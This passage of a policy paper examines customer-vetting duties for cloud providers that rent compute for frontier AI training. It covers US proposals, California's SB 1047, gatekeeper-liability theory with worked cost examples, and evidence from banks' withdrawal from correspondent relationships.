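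Providers had to file the AI reports within 15 days of learning of a relevant transaction. The reports had to give the expected number of operations, the start and end dates, the chip type, and the customer's security practices, including any breach in the past four years that exposed its model.

Commerce could also impose "special measures" forbidding or restricting accounts for a particular foreign person, or for everyone in a country where significant numbers of people used American cloud services for cyberattacks or resold them to attackers. This power is plainly modelled on section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act and has the same ten-day deadline for telling Congress. A special measure would last a year unless Commerce extended it, and providers would have at least 180 days to comply. Violators could face a civil penalty of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction,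 whichever was greater. Wilful violators could go to prison.

Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and no final rule followed. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, which removed the presidential instruction behind the AI reports and the reseller duties. The older order appears to remain in force. The White House's *Message to the Congress on Strengthening and Promoting Innovation* (2025), sent four days before Trump took office, still listed it among the measures in the national emergency over cyberattacks, and there is no public sign that anyone has revoked it since.

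Commerce could therefore still issue a rule requiring the identity checks, but it has shown little interest in doing so. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* (2026) lists the law firm's selection of items from the department's latest regulatory agenda. It shows no such rule as pending, completed or withdrawn, but does include a long-term plan for a rule on certain data centre transactions.

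Even if it had been finished, the rule would have left out most of what Egan and Heim wanted, because it covered only foreign customers. A provider would have had nothing to report about OpenAI's training runs at Abilene, for example. Heim and colleagues therefore recommended extending the record keeping to American customers who use frontier-scale compute.

### California's cluster clause and the bills in Congress

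California's Senate Bill 1047, which passed the legislature in August 2024 but never became law, is best known for the safety duties it would have placed on developers. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to vet their customers. Whenever a customer, American or foreign, used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. For repeat customers, the operator would have had to do this again before each use. It would also have had to keep the records for seven years, show them to the state's attorney general on request, and be able to shut down promptly everything the customer was running.

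The bill mainly covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and 100 million dollars to train. It defined a cluster as machines on a fast shared network with a peak of at least 10^20 operations per second, which is roughly the 8-bit peak of 50,000 H100s. A cluster of 40,000 H100s would have fallen outside the clause, although on the earlier assumptions it could finish a 10^26-operation training run in about ten weeks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. A year later he signed a narrower law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, which requires developers to publish their safety practices but does not require cloud providers to vet customers.

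US export law covers the shipment of a chip but does not explicitly cover its use over the internet from another country. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department regulate such access by foreign persons where it sees a serious risk to national security or foreign policy (text and House debate in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). One sponsor gave the example of a Chinese firm renting advanced chips in an overseas data centre. Under the bill, Commerce could require a licence for this.

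The bill does not explicitly require providers to vet customers, but they would have to identify them to obey whatever restrictions Commerce wrote. The definition of remote access also covers access given negligently, so a provider that never asked who its customers were could violate those restrictions. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee. Another bill tracker, PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*, still listed it there in August. The bill will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Meanwhile, Commerce issued the remote access rule under its existing powers.

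A smaller proposal, the Cloud Security Act, dates from 26 June 2026. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), it would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce. Its sponsors are Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China. Gottheimer said it would give companies "the legal clarity they need" to make such reports.

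### The European Union, the United Kingdom and China

The European Union considered requiring online services to know their business customers while it was drafting its Digital Services Act, as the American think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) noted at the time in *Comments to the U.S. Commerce Department on Deterring Malicious Cyber-Enabled Threats* (2021). The final act requires online marketplaces, but not companies that rent out compute, to trace traders. Under the EU's AI Act, developers must notify the European Commission when a model's training reaches a threshold of 10^25 operations. The Commission does not routinely receive cloud providers' records that it could use to check those notices.

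In 2023, the UK government was considering how measuring compute might help it govern large models, according to Egan and Heim. No British statute appears to require cloud providers to vet customers on this basis.

China has the broadest identity rule of the three. Its 2015 counter-terrorism law requires internet businesses, banks, hotels and car rental firms to check customers' identities and refuse anyone who will not be identified. The rule has no compute threshold and does not require providers to ask what customers intend to train. It gives the authorities a name for each account, which is roughly what the first half of Commerce's draft would have done for foreign customers in the United States.

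### The duties beside the banking steps

| Step for a correspondent bank | Egan and Heim | Commerce's 2024 draft | California's SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Yes, above the threshold | Yes, if foreign | Yes, above the threshold |
| Identify its beneficial owners | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ask what the account is for | Yes, in general terms | Only in reports on AI training | Yes |
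| Consider the customer's supervisor | No | No | No |
| Examine the customer's own controls | Only if safety rules become mandatory | For foreign resellers, their identity checks | No |
| Deal with nested relationships | Ask about subletting | Resellers must vet their own customers | No specific duty |
| Monitor activity | Compare use with stated purpose | Have ways to detect large training runs | Repeat the checks before each large use |
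| Report to the authorities | Customers matching a risk profile | Every large foreign training run | Records on request |
| End the service | On government order, or if unvetted | On government order, or if unverified | Must be able to shut everything down |

The reseller provisions in Commerce's draft are the closest match to correspondent banking, in which a New York bank relies on a foreign bank to know the foreign bank's customers. An American provider could have left resellers to identify their own customers, but it would have had to make sure they did and drop any that would not.

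The most demanding part of a bank's examination of a customer is the review of the customer's own controls. The proposals and laws largely omit this review for the developer itself. Only Egan and Heim's design leaves room for questions about a developer's safety practices, which providers would start asking once the government had made such practices compulsory. A provider could complete every step in Commerce's draft without assessing whether the developer was careful.

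Banks report payments that look suspicious, but Commerce's draft would have required a report on every foreign training run of a certain kind, whether or not it looked suspicious. This is closer to the reports US banks file on all cash transactions above $10,000. Such a rule suits a provider that cannot judge what a model is for, but it leaves that judgment to a government office, and Commerce has no established counterpart to FinCEN.

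ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) pointed out that cloud providers lack the legal protection banks have when they report customers, and that banks' reports are more useful because banks can see the content of a transaction. The Cloud Security Act seems to be aimed at the lack of legal protection.

### Cost and effectiveness

Commerce estimated that one identity check would cost a provider 39 dollars and take 20 minutes. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents hosting companies and other internet businesses, contrasted this with a 2022 survey of banks, in which a single customer review cost 500 to 4,500 dollars and took 31 to 210 days. Banks' reviews go well beyond the identity checks in the draft, so the survey probably overstates what cloud providers would have paid. DataBreachToday reported that Commerce put the cost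 to the whole industry at up to 170 million dollars a year, across as many as 1,837 providers and resellers. That averages about 93,000 dollars each, which matters far more to a small hosting company than to Amazon.

The draft would also have required more checks than it appeared to, because a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them, and a foreigner could claim to be American to avoid the rule. Both the coalition and ITIF concluded that the draft would in practice mean identity checks for Americans as well.

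Egan and Heim answer the cost objection with their threshold, which is aimed at customers who spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run. Only large, well-resourced providers can serve such customers. Even at the top of the banks' range, a review would cost $4,500 on an order that might be worth $140 million. This is a good defence of their scheme, but it doesn't apply to a rule that covers every foreign account. Commerce replied that procedures could vary with a provider's size and risks, and that a provider with a good programme against abuse could apply for an exemption. ITIF objected that the department could revoke the exemption, which the draft allowed it to do at any time.

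Critics also doubted that the checks would work. A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security had concluded in 2023 that such identity checks were unlikely to reduce foreign abuse of American infrastructure, a finding that the Internet Infrastructure Coalition quoted. ITIF said attackers get around such checks by using stolen cards, false identities and shell companies, or by buying accounts that somebody else has already verified.

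This is strong evidence against the draft as a measure against hacking, for which a small server is often enough. It is weaker evidence against using the draft to oversee frontier training, because a stolen credit card would not cover the rental of 25,000 chips for four months. Egan and Heim accept that shell companies remain a problem at any scale. They suggest that government investigators could make spot checks, which is feasible when there are few customers.

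### Privacy law

The most serious legal objection is that Commerce's draft conflicted with the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts what providers of computing services may tell the government about their customers. Salgado and Litt (2024) made this argument in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) set it out in detail. Under the act, the government generally needs a subpoena, court order or warrant to make a provider hand over a customer's name, address or payment details. The draft required providers to include those details in their AI reports without any such process. Commerce relied on a general law about emergency economic powers, but CDT argued that a general law cannot override specific protections that Congress has written elsewhere.

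Egan and Heim usually answer privacy concerns by saying that a provider can count chip-hours without looking at anyone's code or data. That addresses the worry about trade secrets but not the legal objection, because the Stored Communications Act protects the customer's identity as well as its files. In reply to earlier comments about European and Californian privacy law, Commerce had said that the information it wanted was either unprotected or covered by exemptions. It never published a response to the argument about the Stored Communications Act because it never issued a final rule.

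To avoid this difficulty, Congress could authorise the reports, or providers could keep the records and release them when an official produces a subpoena. CDT said that the draft's record keeping, unlike its compulsory reports, raised no problem under the act. Heim and colleagues separate records from reports, so the objection would not rule out their approach, but warnings would come more slowly.

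CDT still objected to how much data the draft would have made providers store. It warned that many providers would keep copies of passports, including those of journalists and dissidents, to prove they had checked customers' identities, and that these copies would attract the hackers the rule was meant to stop. CDT asked Commerce to have providers destroy Americans' documents promptly after checking them, and to require less data about foreigners and for less time. A high compute threshold would remove most individuals from the system.

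### Dependence on American firms

American companies dominate the cloud market, so other governments had reason to care about a rule that let Washington see who was training large models and order providers to cut customers off. Allison and Triolo report that a group of French AI experts warned President Macron that the plan threatened privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". ITIF feared that European governments would use the plan to justify shutting American providers out of their markets, as France's security certificate for cloud services already tends to do.

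Allison and Triolo suggest US officials could reply that the rule was narrow and would at first affect only the few foreign companies able to train the most advanced models. They add that most leading developers in friendly democracies had already promised to share such information voluntarily. The reply is fair for the AI reports, but the identity checks and special measures had a much wider reach.

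To deal with the problem, Egan and Heim propose persuading other countries to adopt matching rules, starting with those that have many data centres, and founding an international body modelled on FATF. They also note that the United States could eventually enforce the scheme by withholding chips from countries or companies that refused to take part.

Allison and Triolo's alternative would give the US government less control. Developers would report large training runs to their own governments, which would share selected information on agreed terms. American cloud providers would confirm that a customer had notified its government, without routinely passing the details to US authorities. The agreement would still need a way to handle developers from countries outside it, and Allison and Triolo consider bringing in China the hardest part.

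## Why penalties can lead intermediaries to refuse whole groups

Commerce's draft would have fined cloud providers that failed to check their foreign customers, much as US law fines banks. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman set out the theory behind such penalties in *Gatekeepers* (1986). He asked when the law should punish people who are neither the main wrongdoers nor the main beneficiaries of misconduct but might be able to prevent it. He defined a gatekeeper as a private party that can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. For example, an accountant can refuse to approve a company's books, and a cloud provider such as Oracle could switch off a customer's chips.

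Kraakman thought this kind of liability likely to work under four conditions:

- penalties on the wrongdoers themselves do not deter them enough
- gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to step in
- gatekeepers can stop the misconduct reliably, whatever alternatives the market offers the wrongdoer
- the law can get gatekeepers to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost

Cloud providers may be unreliable gatekeepers, since a developer they refuse can sometimes buy its own chips. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) argues that punishing gatekeepers makes sense only if it deters wrongdoing more cheaply than penalizing the people and firms responsible directly, which is hard to prove. An American regulator can fine an American developer directly, so it gains most from a gatekeeper when the developer is abroad. But a provider worried about penalties is also most likely to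 refuse foreign developers outright.

### High fines and useless reports

Fines can also make gatekeepers' reports less informative. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) presents the first formal model of money-laundering enforcement. In the model, a bank pays to monitor a payment, receives an imperfect signal of whether the payment is laundering, and decides whether to report it. A short report cannot convey everything the bank knows, so the government decides how hard to investigate based only on whether the bank filed one. If the government successfully prosecutes a payment that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. The bank pays no fine for reporting an innocent payment.

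Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 payments are laundering and that the bank's signal is right nine times in ten for both laundering and innocent payments. It will flag 90 of the laundering payments and 990 innocent ones. If the bank reports only those 1,080, investigators know where to look, because one in 12 of the reported payments is laundering, compared with about one in 900 of the rest.

Now suppose monitoring costs 5 dollars a payment, a report costs 100 dollars, and investigators uncover one in a hundred of the laundering payments that the bank doesn't report. Monitoring every payment and reporting the flagged ones costs the bank $158,000 and saves it an average of 0.9 fines. Reporting the other 8,920 payments as well would cost another $892,000 and save it an average of 0.1 more fines.

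Lowest fine that makes the bank monitor: $158,000 ÷ 0.9 ≈ $176,000

Fine above which it reports everything: $892,000 ÷ 0.1 ≈ $8.9 million

Once the bank reports every payment, its reports don't help investigators, because reported payments are no more likely to be laundering than payments in general. In the model, prosecutions rise with fines at first, then fall back to the level they would have reached if the bank had not monitored payments. Takáts also concluded that fines should be lower for more harmful crimes, because governments investigate those crimes harder, which already makes a missed case more likely to come to light.

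American figures from the period fit the model. FinCEN's fines for failing to report grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004, and the number of reports from banks rose about twice as fast after 2001 as before. Prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. But much else changed in law enforcement after September 2001, so the fines may not have caused these trends.

A more careful study from Italy, *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), found contrary evidence. It used confidential data on inspections and reports to estimate how banks responded to being inspected. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. Pressure from regulators may therefore improve reporting when it starts from a moderate level.

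Cloud providers would be less likely to overwhelm officials with reports. Commerce's draft left little to the provider's judgment, and Egan and Heim's threshold would cover so few customers that officials could read every report.

### The decision to keep or drop a customer

The bank in Takáts's model has to process the payment. Real banks and cloud providers can also turn the customer away, which protects them from future violations more surely than a report does. A provider that cares only about profit will keep a customer if:

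revenue > cost of vetting + (probability of a violation × penalty)

Revenue here means what the provider has left after the ordinary costs of serving the customer. The probability is the chance that the customer breaks the rules and the authorities penalise the provider for it.

The $25 million penalty below is the fine that the American bank Riggs received for failing to report suspicious activity, according to Takáts. The other figures are illustrative. Each year, the start-up spends $100,000 on compute and the large developer spends $300 million. The cloud provider keeps 30 per cent of each amount after ordinary costs.

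| | Small respondent bank | Small foreign AI start-up | Large developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue after ordinary costs | $60,000 | $30,000 | $90 million |
| Vetting and monitoring | $45,000 | $10,000 | $2 million |
| Probability of a violation and penalty | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Probability × $25 million | $25,000 | $25,000 | $250,000 |
| Left over | −$10,000 | −$5,000 | $87.75 million |
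| Decision | Drop | Drop | Keep |

Without a penalty, all three customers would be worth keeping. With the penalty, the provider drops the two small customers but keeps the large developer, even though it is ten times as likely to cause a violation. The provider drops the start-up once the penalty exceeds $20 million, but would keep the large developer until the penalty reached $8.8 billion.

If the start-up were instead in a country where the provider put the probability at 0.01 per cent, the expected penalty would fall to $2,500 and the provider would keep the start-up as a customer. The formula therefore predicts that providers will drop small customers in countries they consider risky and keep their largest customers almost regardless of risk.

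A provider seldom knows the true probability for a particular customer. It starts from the reputation of the customer's country and has to pay to learn more. Some of that cost, such as hiring lawyers who understand the local company register, is the same for one customer as for a hundred. Suppose a country has ten start-ups, each worth $20,000 a year to the provider after the cost of vetting it, and that local expertise costs $300,000 a year. The provider will leave the country even if it believes all ten are honest. It would stay in a larger country with the same risks but a hundred such start-ups.

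The provider also ignores the harm its refusal does to other people, such as the shopkeeper who can no longer pay Ohio. A government that sets penalties according to the harm from missed violations, without counting the harm from refusals, will tend to set them too high.

Raising prices instead of refusing customers can backfire, even though another $6,000 a year would make the start-up profitable to serve again. Hamdani (2003) explains in *Gatekeeper Liability* that honest customers may find the higher price not worth paying, while those planning something illegal may expect to gain enough to pay it. The provider could then lose only its law-abiding customers. Hamdani also recognises that liability encourages gatekeepers to monitor their clients and prevent misconduct, so the overall effect depends partly on how well monitoring works.

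### Customers too valuable to refuse

The large developer in the table is a modest customer by current standards. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion…* (2026) lists signed compute contracts worth about $730 billion for OpenAI and $672 billion for Anthropic, together about 89 per cent of its total. AIStockWire, an investors' tracker, counts deals at face value, including optional maximums, so its totals are rough upper figures, but they still show a highly concentrated market. A cloud provider may have built much of its business around a single developer, so it can't drop that customer as easily as a New York bank with thousands of respondents can drop one of them.

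Some cloud providers also own shares in AI developers. Amazon and Google together own 28 per cent of Anthropic, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), OpenAI announced a $50 billion investment from Amazon. Amazon has since completed the investment and holds about 5 per cent of OpenAI, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI after the developer restructured in October 2025, but OpenAI has sold many new shares since.

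| Provider and developer | Ownership | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | 14.6%, worth about $161 billion at the November share sale | At least $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Google and Anthropic | 13.4%, worth about $147 billion | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon and OpenAI | About 5% | Part of the $248 billion that Amazon has signed with OpenAI and Anthropic together |
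| Microsoft and OpenAI | About 27% in October 2025 | $250 billion |
| Oracle and OpenAI | None known | About $300 billion |

OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11 per cent of Microsoft's revenue, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). Oracle may be more exposed, since all of the $300 billion listed for it in AIStockWire's tracker comes from OpenAI. In November 2026, after raising $20 billion, Oracle publicly insisted that its OpenAI contract was fully funded (Dina, 2026). A company under such financial scrutiny would think hard before cutting off the customer whose payments justify its spending.

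Tuch lists financial dependence on clients among the known flaws of gatekeeping, and owning part of a client makes that dependence worse. If losing access to Amazon's chips cut Anthropic's value by 10 per cent, Amazon's stake in Anthropic would lose about $16 billion. Amazon would also risk losing Anthropic's contracted spending, which averages at least $11 billion a year. A $25 million penalty would be trivial compared with either sum.

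Cloud contracts could discourage a provider from acting on suspicion. Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud compute, much of it payable regardless of use, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026). But Anthropic can end its minimum-spend deals with Amazon, Google and Microsoft if the supplier doesn't fix a material breach, AIStockWire reports. A provider that suspended service without a clear legal basis might give Anthropic grounds to end its deal.

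Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as belonging mainly to "strategic business partners". Having no vote limits their control over Anthropic but doesn't reduce how much money they could lose. Ownership could make them better overseers in one respect, because a serious accident would damage their investment, so they have good reason to press for safety in private. But they have less reason to report a violation to the government, since the report could itself lower the share price.

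Amazon and Google also sell models that compete with Claude. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic warned investors that its cloud providers might put their own needs or those of its rivals first, and might learn things about its operations that help them compete. Anthropic called the resulting conflicts "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". A legal duty to vet Anthropic would give these companies another reason to ask for sensitive information. They have reason to be lenient with Anthropic because they have invested in it and harsh because they compete with it, and an outsider could struggle to tell which had influenced a decision.

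### Changing the incentives

Tying the penalty to the size of the transaction would do much to protect small customers. If the transaction is taken to be a year's spending, the maximum penalty in Commerce's draft ($250,000 or twice the transaction) would reduce the start-up's expected penalty from $25,000 to $250, and the provider would keep the start-up as a customer. The large developer's expected penalty would rise from $250,000 to $6 million, which would justify more careful vetting. However, providers also fear consequences that do not shrink with the size of the customer, such as an investigation and damage to their reputation.

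A safe harbour, which protects a company from penalties if it meets set conditions, lowers the probability in the formula. Takáts suggested a period free of fines for banks that report well. He also proposed charging banks a fee for each report to discourage useless ones, and possibly returning the money to the industry. However, the fee would add to the cost of keeping a suspicious customer.

Safe harbours are hard to draft. Tuch examined a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels to give immunity to gatekeepers that report their suspicions. If the immunity is narrow, the gatekeeper still has to meet its other legal duties, and its report could show that it knew of warning signs. If the immunity is broad, the gatekeeper has little reason to keep checking once it has reported. A law protecting cloud providers that report their customers would need to deal with the same problem, perhaps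 by making protection depend on continued checks.

Shared vetting reduces the cost of vetting each customer. If a common file cut the start-up's vetting from $10,000 to $2,000, the provider would keep it as a customer even with the $25 million penalty. But every provider relying on the file would repeat any mistake in it. Sharing could also reveal activity that no single provider can see. In *Multiple Gatekeepers*, Tuch criticised earlier theory for assuming that one gatekeeper acts alone or that each can stop the wrongdoing by itself. That assumption fails when a developer divides its training among several clouds, and the providers may have nothing to report until they compare records.

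If a duty begins only above a high threshold, a provider risks no penalty for serving a start-up below it, provided that no other rule imposes one. This is the best protection against de-risking in Egan and Heim's scheme. But providers remain responsible for the customers whose revenue they depend on most, so the threshold does not address that dependence.

Rules on independence might help with that. In *AI Gatekeepers*, Langenbucher studies the auditors, law firms and certifiers that check whether companies comply with AI laws. She argues that strict liability would suit them badly because the standards are still vague, and that it could encourage both excessive monitoring and overly favourable certificates. She prefers accreditation, independence requirements and disclosure of testing methods. Similar rules for cloud providers could separate the staff who vet a developer from those who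 manage the investment in it. Egan and Heim propose letting the government order a provider to end service, which would go further because the provider would no longer have to choose between its duty and its shareholding.

Theory alone cannot establish how often this happens. The decisions in the worked example depend on the numbers used. If the penalty were half as large, the provider would keep both small customers. Providers may also drop customers for ordinary commercial reasons. If the island bank brought in $40,000 instead of $60,000, that would not cover the cost of vetting it, even with no penalty. A fall in the number of accounts is therefore not enough to show that penalties caused it. Researchers would need to compare similar customers before and after a change in the rules, or in countries that regulators treat differently. Bank records allow some of these comparisons, and the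 remote access rule may make others possible for the cloud.

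## Studies of banks withdrawing from countries and regions

Researchers can use Swift's records of payment messages to count how many foreign banks each country's banks deal with. These counts are the best evidence of where correspondent banks have withdrawn, but they show little about why. Researchers have studied the reasons by surveying banks and by comparing countries and firms before and after regulators changed their approach. Nobody publishes a comparable count of cloud accounts, so it would be much harder to notice cloud providers withdrawing from a region.

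### Fewer links, more payments

CPMI treats a corridor as a one-way route between two countries that carried at least one payment message in the year. An active correspondent is a foreign bank at the other end of such a route, and a bank active in several corridors counts once in each. If banks in Fiji exchanged messages with three banks in the United States and two in Australia, Fiji would have five active correspondents.

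Rice, von Peter and Boar (2020) found in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* that the number of active correspondents fell by 20 per cent between 2011 and 2018, while corridors fell from about 10,800 to 9,800. CPMI (2023) extended the counts to 2022. Its figures for 22 sub-regions imply that the worldwide number of active correspondent links fell by a third, from about 187,000 in 2011 to 125,000 in 2022.

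| Region | All links, 2011–22 | Dollar links, 2011–22 | Change in 2017 | Change in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean | −47% | −50% | −6.6% | −5.9% |
| Oceania | −38% | −55% | −6.7% | −4.9% |
| Africa | −34% | −41% | −5.4% | −4.2% |
| Eastern Europe | −34% | −46% | −5.9% | −2.8% |
| Rest of Europe | −34% | −41% | −5.8% | −3.3% |
| Asia | −30% | −39% | −5.2% | −1.7% |
| North America | −19% | −19% | −2.9% | −2.3% |

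The size of the fall depends on how it is counted. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, also used Swift's data and found a drop of only 6 per cent between 2011 and 2016, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Basel* (2017). CPMI's tables imply a drop of more than 10 per cent over those years in every region except North America. CPMI also counts a link that carried one message in a year the same as one that carried a million, so banks could lower the count by closing many barely used accounts without their customers noticing.

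Payments grew while the number of links fell. In 2020, for example, links fell by 4 per cent, but payments rose by 2 per cent in number and 7 per cent in value, according to BIS's *Correspondent banking trends persisted in 2020, even as payment landscape changed*. This suggests that most customers could still send money abroad, but part of the growth may come from double counting. Suppose the island bank in the earlier example loses its New York account and starts sending its dollar payments through a bank in Sydney. Swift may then record two messages for a single payment by the shopkeeper, one from the island to Sydney and another from Sydney to New York. Rice and colleagues could not tell how much of the increase came from longer chains like this.

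Researchers used records of the deposits that banks hold in other countries to estimate how many countries could still send payments to one another. In 2018, the 214 countries and territories in the data formed nearly 46,000 pairs of sender and receiver. At least 14 per cent of the pairs had a direct link, 74 per cent could route a payment through a third country, and 6 per cent needed two countries in between. Eight destinations could not receive payments by any of these routes, and four Pacific islands could not send them either. Only 47 countries report these deposits, so some places that seemed cut off may have had links missing from the data.

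### Mergers and risky countries

When two banks merge, they may need only one account in New York instead of two, so the number of links falls without anyone being refused. CPMI's country figures also include the number of local banks using Swift, which helps to identify where this could have happened.

| Country | Links to foreign banks | Local banks | Number of payments | Value of payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
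| Italy | −30% | −38% | −6% | −20% |
| Sweden | −43% | +28% | +22% | −8% |
| Nigeria | −10% | +39% | +110% | +16% |
| Fiji | −66% | +17% | +43% | +61% |
| Vanuatu | −65% | +33% | +38% | +14% |
| Tonga | −49% | +25% | +28% | −33% |
| Jamaica | −47% | +83% | +170% | +57% |
| Belize | −54% | −11% | −27% | −30% |

*Changes from 2011 to 2022, from CPMI's country table.*

Italy lost a larger share of its banks than of its links, so mergers and closures at home could account for its whole loss of links. They can't account for Fiji's loss, because Fiji gained banks while losing two thirds of its links. Mergers among the large correspondents do not explain much. Rice and colleagues note that most of these happened before 2012. They also tested whether countries whose banking became more concentrated lost more correspondents. Concentration alone explained 5 per cent of the differences between countries,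 and it had no detectable effect once they allowed for other causes.

Country risk does not fully explain the withdrawal either. Sweden lost 43 per cent of its links and Nigeria 10 per cent, although most compliance officers would consider Nigeria riskier. Swedish banks probably had more overlapping accounts that they could do without.

On average, however, riskier countries did lose more correspondents. Rice and colleagues compared the percentage of correspondents that each country lost between 2012 and 2018 with its economy, legal record and use of technology. Countries that FATF had repeatedly named as high-risk lost about 20 percentage points more than others. A 20-point rise on an index of perceived corruption was associated with a loss about 4 per cent larger. Countries with stronger economic growth and trade kept more of their correspondents. The number of years a country had been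 under US sanctions did not have the expected effect, partly because some long-sanctioned countries, such as South Sudan, gained correspondents.

The size of a country's economy made little difference to the percentage of correspondents it lost. This is only partly consistent with the exit formula, which predicts that banks will leave small markets first. But losing half its correspondents harms a country that started with six far more than one that started with six hundred.

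Rice and colleagues call their analysis preliminary, and researchers cannot tell from national totals how much of the withdrawal was de-risking. If a country with weak controls loses half its links, its correspondents may have dropped every bank there, or they may have examined each bank and kept the good ones. To tell which happened, researchers would need to know whether well-run banks in the country lost their accounts as often as badly run ones.

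### The reasons banks gave

In 2015 the World Bank surveyed banks and regulators and received answers from 110 banking authorities, 20 large banks and 170 smaller local and regional banks, according to its *Withdrawal from Correspondent Banking* (2015). About half of the authorities, slightly more than half of the smaller banks and 75 per cent of the large international banks reported a decline in correspondent relationships, the World Bank said in a summary. The services most affected included international transfers, cheque clearing and trade finance. The large banks' cuts between 2012 and 2015 ranged from 5 per cent of relationships to half at one bank, according to the South China Morning Post's *Financial Stability Board chronicles the demise of correspondent banking*.

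The survey also provided some of the most direct evidence of de-risking. The World Bank (2015) said some banks appeared to be cutting off entire classes of customers because of their country or the type of service they offered, without assessing them individually.

It is harder to say how common this was. The Center for Global Development, a research organisation in Washington, said that banks answered the survey inconsistently, so the results showed how many banks had cut relationships but not how many relationships were lost worldwide. It also warned that companies that had lost their accounts might have been more likely to respond to the World Bank's parallel survey of money transfer companies.

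Later surveys found that the problem was widespread but far from universal. The IFC (2017), the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, reported that 27 per cent of the banks it surveyed had seen declines, including 35 per cent of those in sub-Saharan Africa. The IMF took part in surveying 216 banks in 17 Arab countries about how they had been affected as customers of correspondent banks. That survey did not try to measure the effect on the countries' economies.

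The reasons banks gave for ending relationships varied with who was asked and how. Rice and colleagues report that, in the FSB's 2017 survey of 300 banks in 50 jurisdictions, about 40 per cent cited a change in business strategy, about a third said that relationships were no longer profitable because of the required checks or for other economic reasons, and about 22 per cent cited compliance or reputation.

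Respondent banks put more emphasis on regulation. For *Broken Relationships*, Borchert, De Haas and colleagues (2023) surveyed 131 banks in late 2019 and got complete answers from 91, in 28 economies across Central and Eastern Europe, the former Soviet Union, the Middle East and North Africa. The most common explanation for losing a correspondent, at 37 per cent, was that the relationship did not bring in enough business to justify the extra customer checks. Another 32 per cent said correspondents had left because of stricter enforcement of money-laundering rules. Only 3 per cent pointed to lower demand from their own customers. Respondent banks can judge local demand well, but they have to guess at their correspondents' reasons, and it is more comfortable for them to blame American regulators than their own controls.

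The most common answer in that survey combines low revenue and costly checks, which people often treat as rival causes. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) quotes figures from one bank in the United Kingdom. A correspondent account normally cost no more than £2,400 to maintain, but enhanced checks could add £7,000 to £20,000. An account that earned £5,000 would therefore be profitable under ordinary checks but lose money under enhanced ones, even if the bank did not fear a fine.

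The US government reached a similar conclusion in its 2023 strategy on de-risking, which Congress had requested in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020. After consulting more than three dozen organisations, the US Treasury (2023) named profitability as the main factor in banks' decisions. It added that profitability depended partly on the cost of compliance, according to the law firm Orrick (2023). Regulation can therefore influence banks' decisions by reducing profitability, so the two are not entirely separate explanations. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation but Lists Steps* (2023) criticised the strategy for revealing little about causes.

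### Payments after a FATF listing

Three times a year, FATF publishes a list of countries whose defences against money laundering it considers inadequate. Being put on the list, or "greylisted", is a warning to banks everywhere. Collin and colleagues studied greylisting because it is a sudden change in risk that has little to do with a country's trade. The publication dates are fixed in advance, so a listing is unlikely to fall in the same month as some other shock to the country's payments.

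The researchers obtained Swift's monthly counts of customer payments between every pair of countries from January 2004 to August 2014. They compared each greylisted country's payments before and after its listing with those of countries not on the list at the time, allowing for each country's existing trend in payments. Greylisted countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments than expected after listing, but the number they sent did not fall.

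If correspondents had closed the accounts of banks in greylisted countries, payments should have fallen in both directions. The drop in incoming payments alone suggests that banks abroad were refusing or discouraging particular transfers, such as remittances or payments for exports. The effect was about the same whether FATF asked governments to take note of a country's failings or told them to consider the risks more actively. Only the second kind of listing led American regulators to call for enhanced checks, so the stigma of being listed may have mattered more than any specific instruction.

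The decline in payments came mainly from countries with weaker rules, while payments from the United States and other FATF members held up. Collin and colleagues had expected banks in strictly regulated countries to pull back most. They suggest that banks in countries with weaker rules may have no cheap way to check a customer and so refuse the payment. However, countries whose banks had a presence in the United States sent fewer payments to greylisted countries, which suggests that American enforcement may influence decisions elsewhere.

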